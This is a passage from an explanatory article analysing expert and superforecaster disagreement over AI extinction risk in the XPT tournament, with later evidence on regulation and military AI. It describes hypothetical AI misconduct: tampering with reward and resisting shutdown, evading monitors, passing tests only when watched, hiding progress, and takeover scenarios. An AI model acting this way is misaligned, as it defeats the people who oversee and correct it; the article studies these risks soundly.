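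### Whether AI could kill on that scale

According to Hadshar, people with high forecasts named engineered pathogens, nuclear war, attacks on supply chains, tiny self-replicating machines, and technologies that nobody has yet imagined as ways powerful AI could kill hundreds of millions of people. Team 337 cited the shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic as a sign of how much harm an AI could do by controlling logistics. The team also worried that armed forces would rely on AI they did not understand and unintentionally end up in a nuclear war.

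Some of these disasters would not require AGI. Team 340 pointed out that narrow AI, built for a particular task, could contribute to a catastrophe if people used it with nuclear materials or pathogens, or to run energy, food and financial systems. A forecaster who expected AGI after 2100, or never, could therefore still see a substantial risk of AI catastrophe. This may be one reason both groups' forecasts were several times higher for catastrophe than for extinction.

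Team 343 did not think high intelligence would be enough to create a weapon that could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone would also have to gain new knowledge through laboratory work, then produce and deploy the weapon, perhaps with help from the people it would kill. Team 342 added that AI could also help defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine development, though it admitted countermeasures would take time.

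Team 336 expected armed resistance to an AI that tried to do without people. Such an AI would first need its own mines, chip factories and robots, and the United States, Russia, China and other military powers would probably try to stop it while it was acquiring them. This argument is strong if the AI develops slowly and people can see what it is doing. It is much weaker if the AI improves itself within weeks, or if people build the factories and robots themselves because they find them useful. The argument therefore depends partly on the earlier dispute about self-improvement.

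Team 338 recorded the reply to all these practical objections that an AGI could invent technologies people cannot foresee. This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, since people in 1900 would not have listed nuclear weapons among the dangers of their century. But it gives a forecaster no reason to choose 10% over 1%, and no evidence available in 2022 could have refuted it.

Team 341 argued that "all it takes is one careless actor" to create such an AI. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 developers and a risk of 0.1% each, the total is about 9.5%, which is near the AI experts' 12% for catastrophe. The calculation assumes that developers learn nothing from one another, but a serious accident at one company would probably make governments and other companies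 more careful, which would lower the total.

### The last few thousand people

The practical objections are much stronger against extinction than against catastrophe. A disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave more than seven billion people alive, whereas the extinction question resolves "yes" only if no more than about one person in 1.6 million survives.

Team 344 noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 people live in uncontacted groups, which do not depend on the rest of civilisation. Team 343 argued that an AGI would have no reason to spend resources hunting down people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea, who would be no more of a threat to it than raccoons. Team 339 thought that even a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to turn everything it can into paperclips, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle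 village.

Team 342 overstated the argument when it wrote that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. If the tribe had fewer than 5,000 members and everyone else died, the result would still count as extinction under the tournament's definition. Even all uncontacted peoples together are estimated to number only twice that threshold, which leaves little margin. The Sahara's population is a better example because it is 400 times the threshold, although many people there trade with the outside world and would suffer if it collapsed.

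The main argument that an AI would want to kill people, which Team 341 attributed to its AI expert, concerned self-protection. Developers train an AI by giving it a reward, a numerical score that it learns to maximize. A capable AI might find it easier to tamper with the source of the reward than to earn it as intended. People who noticed would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down, so it could protect its reward only by stopping them. Whether developers could prevent this is a question about alignment. Even if the argument is right, the AI would have a motive to defeat people who could switch it off but hardly any motive to kill isolated islanders, so the argument supports a high forecast for catastrophe better than a high forecast for extinction.

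Members of team 337 questioned whether an AI would want to kill people. They thought an AI that involved itself in human affairs would be more likely to control people than destroy them, because people could be useful to it. They also asked why it would compete for the Earth's resources when space contains far more. The resources in space do not remove the danger, because an AI would start on Earth and might use whatever was nearest.

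The best answer to the point about remote peoples was that an AI could kill them without looking for them or being hostile to them. Team 338 imagined an AI removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. Team 341 described one converting all available matter into computers, and team 342 suggested that rival AIs might wipe out humanity while fighting each other. But transforming a planet takes far more power than killing a tenth of its people, so a forecaster who relies on these scenarios to predict extinction by 2100 has to believe that AI will become extraordinarily powerful well before then.

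A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, later examined the practical difficulties in more detail. Its lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. It examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try. It concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but that pathogens or deliberate, extreme heating of the planet could plausibly cause extinction.

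RAND's findings support much of what the low forecasters had written about survivors. Vermeer calculated that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, 160 times the XPT's threshold. He regarded communities that isolated themselves as the main obstacle to extinction by disease. By his account, an AI would also need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. But he thought someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and described extinction as very hard but possible. Because his analysis requires a deliberate aim, it leaves out scenarios in which people die as a side effect.

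The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. This is a serious objection to treating the logistics of killing everyone as a lasting protection. It is a weaker reason to raise a forecast for 2100, because an AI that acted slowly might not finish by then. A commenter under Hadshar's post wondered what the forecasts would have been if the tournament had also counted a takeover without mass death. Someone from the project guessed that FRI had chosen extinction and catastrophe because they were easier to define.

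The argument about remote peoples may have kept both groups' extinction forecasts well below their catastrophe forecasts, but it explains little of the disagreement between them. If superforecasters had kept their 2.13% for catastrophe but adopted the AI experts' implied view that 25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, instead of their own 18%, their extinction forecast would have risen only from 0.38% to about 0.53%. If they had instead kept their 18% and adopted the experts' 12% for catastrophe, it would have risen to about 2.1%, most of the way to the experts' 3%. On a logarithmic scale, as used for timing, about a sixth of the gap comes from different views about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The rest comes from different views about whether AI would kill even a tenth of humanity, which depends partly on whether its developers can align it and what people do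 to contain it.

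## Written arguments about alignment difficulty and institutional response

The XPT teams argued about two ways the world might avoid a disaster from powerful AI. Developers might align it, so that it pursues the goals they intend, or governments, companies and armed forces might stop a badly aligned system before it killed many people. Most of the passages Hadshar quotes on these possibilities are only a sentence or two long.

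Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) had already been published and covered the debate much more fully. Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined how AI systems might seek power over people and whether anyone would stop them. One participant, commenting under Hadshar's post, recalled that the tournament's question documents mentioned Carlsmith's estimate. Another thought that about an eighth of their group had imitated his forecast using their own numbers.

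### Safety research and the pace of AI

Members of team 339 expected AI safety research to keep growing because it had become so popular, and they thought it might produce breakthroughs. They added that forecasters tend to underestimate defences against unprecedented dangers. A field's popularity is better evidence that more people will work on a problem than that they will solve it in time. AI itself was also attracting people and money, so safety research could grow without catching up.

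Team 344 thought AI safety work was falling behind. It cited a forecasting contest run by the company Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated AI's progress on most tests but overestimated it on the only test related to safety. The team called this an isolated data point. The result also shows only that progress on the safety test was slower than forecasters expected, not that it was too slow to make AI safe.

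The optimists on team 337 expected developers to restrict each AI to specific functions, build in fail-safes, or use some AIs to check others. How much checking would help depends on whether the AIs make the same mistakes. If each of two checkers misses 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. If similar training leads them to miss mostly the same actions, they could still miss nearly 10%.

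Carlsmith also thought AI could help with safety, but he saw two problems. Developers have strong incentives to make their systems more capable, so a method that works by limiting an AI's abilities may soon be obsolete. And an aligned AI may be unable to work out how to align its successors. Its developers might then build a more capable AI to solve that problem, and another if that one failed, until they had built one they could not control.

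Team 336 worried that developers might get few chances to correct a mistake. Engineers made planes and rockets safer partly by learning from crashes, but Carlsmith thought an escaped virus was a better comparison for misaligned AI. A plane crash does limited damage, whereas a virus spreads and becomes harder to contain. A facility storing a virus that could kill almost everyone should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, which is a stricter standard than engineers apply to bridges.

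Testing may also be less reliable for AI than for planes, because a capable system could behave well only when watched. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted mutants that replicated too fast. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the environment's inputs, they evolved to use their faster replication only some of the time, which let some of them pass. These organisms had no plans or understanding, which suggests that selection alone can produce behaviour that defeats a test.

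The argument that developers will have few chances to get alignment right is strongest if the first serious failure involves a system that people can no longer stop. If weaker systems fail first and do limited damage, developers can learn from those failures, much as aircraft engineers did.

### The argument about reward and shutdown

The most detailed technical argument that Hadshar quotes is from team 341's AI expert and concerns an AI that tampers with its reward and then resists shutdown. The argument closely resembles one in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), and the wording is similar too.

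The paper concerns reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by reward. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation by two of the paper's authors, credits this method with programs that beat people at chess and Go.

Suppose a supervisor presses a button to reward a cleaning robot whenever the floor is clean. The robot could conclude that clean floors bring reward or that button presses do. Both explanations predict the same rewards unless someone presses the button while the floor is dirty. Cohen and colleagues point out that an AI may conclude that people wanted the reward itself to be sent, a conclusion that no observation can refute.

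Tampering would also take little effort, since a robot that can press its own reward button doesn't need to clean. The expert on team 341 expected a capable AI to foresee that people would try to stop it, and thought its efforts to prevent this would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

An AI that controlled its reward would not obviously need to take resources from people as well. Team 341 suggested that the reward could become such a large number that the AI would need ever more computers to keep adding to it. Developers could avoid that problem by setting a maximum reward, but an AI might still gather resources to protect the reward from every possible interruption. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues concluded that a sufficiently advanced AI of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave them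 none for growing food.

The step from tampering to resistance depends on how likely people are to catch the AI. Suppose an AI cares about its total reward over 10,000 days. Honest work earns one unit a day, or 10,000 in all. Tampering earns ten units a day until people notice and switch the AI off. If they have a 1% chance of noticing each day, tampering lasts about 100 days on average and earns about 1,000 units, less than honest work does. If the AI can cut the daily chance to 0.05%, tampering earns nearly 20,000. The two options earn about the same when the daily chance is 0.1%.

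Good monitoring could therefore keep a misaligned AI well behaved as long as it could not evade the monitors. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a contractor named Bob. A company can safely hire him although he cares more about his own money than the company's, because he has no access to its bank account and would probably be caught if he stole. If Bob were a good enough hacker, he could get into the account and avoid being caught.

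Developers might also be able to train AI in ways that avoid the problem. Cohen and colleagues discuss several approaches and their concerns about each. One is myopia, or making an AI care only about reward in the near future. A myopic robot might still press its own button, but it would have little reason to prevent people from switching it off next month. However, many valuable tasks, such as running a company, require long-range planning. Another approach is imitation learning, in which an AI copies what people do instead of searching for whatever earns the most reward.

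A more basic objection is that an AI trained with rewards may not come to care about reward at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. Evolution similarly strengthened whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, yet people use contraception. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses both the objection and the comparison with evolution.

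Later evidence gives the expert's premise some support. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to do what its grader favors, but the researchers did not test whether it would fight to protect its reward.

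In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition, Cohen identified six assumptions that together imply that a sufficiently advanced AI would cause everyone to die. He assigned a probability to each as part of his case for a risk above 35%. If six such assumptions were independent and the risk depended on nothing else, a probability of 84% for each would produce a risk of 35%, while 60% for each would produce about 5%. A forecaster could therefore consider every assumption more likely than not and still reach a much lower estimate than Cohen's.

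Other writers have tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents will tend to seek power whatever their goals are. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the leading theorems. His criticism weakens the claim that almost any capable AI would resist shutdown, but it doesn't refute the narrower argument about reward, which concerns a particular way of training AI.

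### Regulation and human control

Many low forecasters expected people to act once AI became dangerous. The optimists on team 337 thought that regulation and other controls would develop as needed. Someone on team 341 suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws directing their work towards safer projects. One such law might forbid training AIs to "optimize humans". These laws would partly address the worry that one careless developer anywhere could cause a catastrophe, but only while the necessary skills and equipment remain in those countries.

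Commercial incentives are another reason to expect caution. Carlsmith observes that if nobody knew how to build planes that stayed in the air, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. But he doubts that these incentives would be enough for AI, because a misaligned system could be useful and pass every test. Its owner would see a good product, and competitors would feel pressure to release something similar.

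Forecasters with high risk estimates thought short-term profit would take priority. A member of team 341 saw significant risk because large companies pay for AI development and need to make money from it. Members of team 337 expected some people to dismiss the danger because it sounds strange. They thought others might believe in it but give it little attention, since they also have to worry about cancer and car accidents. The team's pessimists did not think regulation was possible, though Hadshar quotes no reason for this view.

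The two sides were partly describing different periods, one before a deadly accident and one after. People could neglect a strange and invisible danger for years, then regulate it quickly once an accident had killed a thousand people. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a visible accident would come before an irreversible one.

A member of team 338 wrote that "a human will always be kept in the loop". Members of team 341 with low forecasts did not expect anyone to give AI sole authority over nuclear weapons or other obvious means of mass killing. Team 344 thought armed forces would have no reason to give AI this authority, because the delays built into nuclear warfare make very fast decisions useless, while an AI might misread a sensor and start a war.

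But team 338 also recorded the opposite view, that militaries wanting to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack might bring AI into the decision in the mistaken belief that it would make fewer errors than people. Team 339 expected a more gradual loss of control, as people handed over responsibility for vital systems because AI was convenient and efficient. Both sides could be right about nuclear weapons, because a president might keep the sole power to order a launch but have only minutes to decide, with little information except an AI's assessment of the attack.

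Refusing to give an AI authority also offers little protection if it can take control without permission. Team 341 imagined a military program developing a computer virus that could override industrial control systems. The virus learns to improve itself, hides its progress, passes its tests and then launches a real attack that nobody ordered. The military's rules on who may authorise an attack make no difference in this scenario, and only good security or successful alignment could have prevented the attack.

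### Why sudden progress matters to both disputes

If AI went from harmless to uncontrollable in a few weeks, researchers would not have enough time to find and correct its faults, and governments would not have enough time to notice the danger and pass laws. Team 336 worried that a company might unexpectedly create AGI just by making a model four times larger. Team 338 added that people might be too slow to restrain an AI that suddenly escaped their control.

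Self-improvement would be especially hard to regulate if it required no new equipment. Members of team 343 thought an AGI could become more intelligent on the same computers by finding more efficient algorithms, or could expand onto existing cloud servers. Officials watching for new data centres or large chip purchases would not detect either change.

A forecaster who treats alignment failure and institutional failure as independent will underestimate the danger if sudden AI progress makes both more likely. Suppose that sudden and gradual progress are equally likely. If progress is sudden, AI has a 60% chance of being misaligned and institutions have a 50% chance of failing to contain it. If progress is gradual, the chances are 20% and 10%. Multiplying the average chances, 40% and 30%, gives a 12% risk that both go wrong. The correct figure is 16%, the average of 30% in the sudden case and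 2% in the gradual case, and most of that risk comes from the sudden case.

Carlsmith distinguishes AI progress that is "sudden" because it takes little time from progress that is "sudden" because it is faster than past trends would predict. Legislators mainly need time, so rapid progress could leave them too little time to respond even if forecasters had predicted it exactly. Carlsmith also distinguishes both kinds of progress from AI that improves itself and from one group gaining a large lead. He thinks each of the four would matter, but that AI could be very dangerous without any of them.

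People who are optimistic about gradual progress usually argue that weaker AIs would misbehave first, in ways people could notice and correct. Carlsmith calls these incidents warning shots. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that people should notice a real problem well before it became catastrophic, but he doubts that noticing would be enough. Developers who punish an AI for lying may teach it to tell only lies that they can't detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so the warnings might become rarer while the problem remained.

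Some companies might continue even after clear warnings. Carlsmith compares AI with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments were discussing it at high levels by the late 1960s, but emissions kept rising. He acknowledges that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause. That would make it harder for an AI company to avoid blame than for one of millions of polluters.

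The XPT had no question about how suddenly AI would advance from human to superhuman ability. McCluskey, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, would have preferred to focus on that question and on when unaligned AGI would become dangerous.

### What low forecasters expected to prevent extinction

The forecasters Hadshar quotes who gave low probabilities of extinction tended to write that researchers would make progress, that people would restrict what AI could do, or that laws would follow. Few of them wrote that alignment would be easy. Team 337's optimists relied on both technical safeguards and regulation. Readers cannot tell from the forecasts alone how much each idea mattered.

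To see why, suppose that a forecaster divides the risk into four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier events have happened:

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(misaligned) × P(response fails) × P(nearly all die).

The next table gives three invented forecasters. The first is worried, and each of the others differs from that person on only one factor.

| Invented forecaster | Powerful AI | Misaligned | Response fails | Nearly all die | Extinction |
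| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 3.2% |
| Trusts institutions | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.38% |
| Trusts alignment | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.40% |

The worried forecaster's estimate is close to the AI experts' median of 3%, and the other two estimates are close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two low forecasters agree on little besides the result. One thinks misalignment is eight times as likely as the other does but expects institutions to contain it.

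The three forecasters would also react differently to new evidence. If experiments convinced them all that misalignment was 80% likely, the one who trusts institutions would raise their forecast from 0.38% to only 0.77%. The one who had trusted alignment would go from 0.40% to 6.4%, the same as the worried forecaster. Evidence that governments were failing to respond would raise the forecast of the person who trusted institutions a lot, and that of the person who trusted alignment only a little.

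The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask XPT participants for the probability of misalignment or of a failed response, but it did collect some evidence about timing and the step from catastrophe to extinction. On the rough estimates in the earlier sections, timing explains between a fifth and a half of the gap between the groups, and the step from catastrophe to extinction explains about a sixth. That leaves somewhere between a third and two thirds for misalignment and failed response together, with no way to divide it between them. This range is itself rough because it combines answers from different sets of respondents.

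Astral Codex Ten suggested another possibility: superforecasters were no more optimistic about alignment but doubted that AI would become far more intelligent than people. Its guess from the XPT answers was that they put AGI by 2100 at about 80% and the chance of superintelligence after that at about 50%, which gives a 40% chance of both. In summer 2022, Metaculus users put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 6%, and 40% of that is 2.4%, close to the superforecasters' 2.13%. This explains the difference from Metaculus well if users there were almost certain of superintelligence. It doesn't fully explain the difference from the XPT's AI experts, because 40% of their 12% is 4.8%, more than twice the superforecasters' figure.

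Alignment and institutional response are hard to separate. If a regulator delays an AI's release and engineers use the time to correct its goals, both alignment and institutional response have contributed. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes an AI that would never seek power in unintended ways from one that doesn't do so in the situations it actually encounters. People can achieve the second by keeping the AI out of dangerous situations, even if its goals are still wrong.

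A separate panel of superforecasters did estimate the steps one by one. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked them to review Carlsmith's report, and he published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares his original probabilities with the panel's from May 2023. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true, and all the premises concern events by 2070.

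| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecaster panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can build powerful AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage, such as $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 5% |
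| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The panel considered alignment harder than Carlsmith did, yet its overall estimate was 1%, compared with his 5%. Multiplying the first three rows gives 42% for the panel and 21% for Carlsmith, so the superforecasters thought it twice as likely as he did that developers would have both the means and the motive to build AI that was hard to align. Multiplying the next two rows, which cover what would follow, gives about 1.3% for the panel and 26% for Carlsmith, about 20 times as high.

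This is good evidence that superforecasters can think alignment is hard and still give a low estimate of the risk, but weaker evidence that they trusted institutions. Humanity might keep its power because governments responded well, because the AI was not capable enough, or because several misaligned AIs opposed one another. The last row is largely a value judgment, as Carlsmith notes, since someone might think a world run by AI could still be good.

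The panel's answers also can't simply stand in for those of the XPT superforecasters, because the panel put AGI by 2070 at 40%, three times the 13% in the XPT's closing survey. The product of the panel's six answers is about 0.2%, while its own overall estimate was 1%. Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022, a month before the XPT began.

### The institutional predictions by December 2026

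The pessimists on team 337 were wrong if they meant that no government would regulate advanced AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

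These laws support the optimists' prediction that regulation would follow as AI became more dangerous, but they mostly require companies to disclose and report what they are doing. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. That delay would matter little if AI improved gradually over decades, but it could be too long if AI improved suddenly.

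Congress had passed no binding statute on frontier AI by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect for 18 months. Meanwhile, federal agencies were using older powers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law.

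Team 337 worried that people would ignore AI risk because it sounds strange. People have not ignored it entirely, since legislators and heads of state were discussing it by 2026. But public attention is only a first step, and no catastrophe has yet tested whether institutions could contain an AI that was actively evading control.

The high forecasters were right that armed forces would adopt AI for speed. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began in February 2026, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That pace put pressure on human review, although the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking each target, because many people were working at once.

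One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek cited press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

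Team 339 had expected this when it wrote that people would build AI into command and control systems. It doesn't refute the low forecasters' narrower prediction about nuclear weapons, since the weapons were conventional and a person still had to approve the strikes. But if officials did rely too much on AI, requiring human approval was not enough to prevent a disastrous mistake.

Official statements on nuclear weapons have so far been consistent with the low forecasters' view. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use these weapons, according to the White House. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account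 called for AI to remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

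## Why the discussion moved so few forecasts

The AI forecasts in the XPT changed during the tournament, but too little to close the gap between the groups. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the median forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 from the first stage, when everyone answered alone, and from the end of the tournament.

| | First stage | End of tournament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
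| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Ratio | 12 | 8 |
| Gap (points) | 5.5 | 2.6 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians more than halved in percentage points, but the ratio of the two fell by just a third. The gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell. Superforecasters spent months in contact with people who were more worried than they were, but their median fell by about a quarter, away from the experts' median. If it had stayed at 0.5%, the final ratio would have been 6.

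Karger also saw some convergence on AI extinction by 2050 and on extinction from all causes, but he put little weight on any of this convergence. The narrowing for 2100 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if every forecast is treated as independent, but teammates read one another's arguments, so their changes may be correlated. A common correction divides the number of forecasts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per team and *ρ* is the correlation between teammates' changes. If, hypothetically, each team had four AI experts and the correlation were 0.3, 29 forecasts would count as about 15 independent ones. Karger added that the experts might have been reacting to the news, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time.

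Outside reviewers also wanted more statistical work. The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, released two on FRI's report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later had an AI model compare the report with the journal version, and the model listed further statistical inference among the major suggestions that were not adopted.

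The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. This is some evidence that low participation doesn't explain the result. But participants chose how active to be, and those who wrote the most may have started with the firmest opinions.

Astral Codex Ten reports that when FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they had mostly kept their views. Metaculus users, by contrast, had raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, suggested that the groups differed because the main news since 2022 was that powerful AI might come sooner, and most XPT participants had already expected AGI by 2100. An earlier date would not remove a forecaster's doubts about what would happen after AGI arrived.

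### Too many questions and too little contact

Participants had little time for any one subject. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the XPT's forecasts, says that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Someone who divided 40 hours evenly among McCluskey's 59 questions would have had about 40 minutes for each, including time to read other people's comments. A biology expert who took part wrote afterwards that on AI he "just went with what everyone else was predicting". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he had come to think FRI should have asked fewer questions.

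The two camps also met late in the tournament. One participant recalled that people had already been working for months, and that FRI no longer required them to post in the forum, as it had in the first team stage. McCluskey thought discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. If he was right, a longer tournament of the same kind would not have helped.

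Many participants blamed the written format. Damien Laird, who took part, had often changed his mind in conversation but could not remember ever doing so in a comment thread where replies came hours or days apart. He kept wanting to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind a disagreement. Karger similarly criticized his own design for giving nobody the job of noticing that two people were stuck and helping them find out why. FRI's rules against sharing dangerous information also limited what the biology expert could tell superforecasters about engineered pathogens.

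The quality of the discussion varied widely. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some of them excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. Participants have described a teammate who thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world, and forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. Someone estimated that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Another participant disagreed with the general complaint about quality and said most of the best discussions came in the later stages. People with a grievance are more likely to post about it, and a few absurd answers hardly affect a median. But such answers could still convince serious participants that the others on the forum were not worth reading.

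Teammates' votes decided who won FRI's prizes for useful comments and explanations. In the first team stage, all the voters came from the writer's own camp, so an argument could win votes without persuading an opponent.

Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters, at 51% compared with 19%. Those rates imply that about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished, so teams that should have been nearly balanced had almost two superforecasters for every expert. (A few people who had left apparently still answered the closing survey, since 78 superforecasters did.) A superforecaster might have met very few AI specialists. McCluskey, whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, did not notice anyone on his team with substantial expertise in machine learning.

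Dropout also makes it harder to measure how far people moved. The published medians for AI extinction cover 29 AI experts. If all 29 had stayed to the end, only about ten of the other 48 experts could have stayed, which seems unlikely. So the medians probably include some people who left before they had heard much from the other side, and whose forecasts could no longer change. Karger acknowledged to Rodriguez and Harris that uneven dropout was a big problem for studying changes of mind. He guessed that those who left would not have moved much anyway, because those who stayed had not, but the two groups may differ.

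These faults were real and probably reduced the movement somewhat. Karger replied that anyone can criticise a study of this kind by saying that people should have spent more time on it, and that the XPT had obtained more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier studies of the same risks. A better reply comes from *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, FRI's account of a smaller 2023 project with 11 sceptics and a group of more concerned participants. Each person had more time and the project included video calls, but it also produced very little convergence.

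### Who signed up

The experts in the XPT had unusually close ties to people who worry about AI. Of the experts, 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. Both figures for experts cover all the fields, so the shares among AI experts could be higher or lower.

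A broader sample of AI specialists might have answered differently. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Anyone who had spent hundreds of hours on AI risk would almost certainly know the term. Concern was still widespread, with 78% agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two clusters, one regarding AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, so a superforecaster who wanted to defer to experts would have had to choose which ones to follow.

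Selection may also have had the opposite effect, making the two groups look closer than they were. Karger suggested that the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned down FRI's invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and would rather do crossword puzzles. Karger was not very concerned about bias among the experts, since their forecasts resembled those from earlier surveys. The resemblance is only mildly reassuring, because the surveys may share the same bias. One large survey of AI researchers in 2022 had a response rate of 17%, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer it.

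A reader of FRI's announcement proposed a more psychological explanation, which nobody has tested. Joining a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for a nuclear strategist, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world.

Selection is a good explanation for the initial gap between the groups but a weaker one for its persistence. Experts who had thought about AI risk for years had presumably met most of the objections already, whereas Astral Codex Ten points out that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments for AI extinction. If so, the experts should have kept their forecasts about the same and the superforecasters should have raised theirs. Instead, the experts' median forecast halved and the superforecasters' fell slightly.

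### Numbers borrowed from elsewhere

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a recently seen number, even if it is a poor guide. FRI's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05%, and a range from 0 to 10%. A commenter under Hadshar's post suspected that the AI experts' median was similar because they had anchored on these estimates. He thought superforecasters were better at resisting an anchor and would also have noticed that several of the estimates came from one community.

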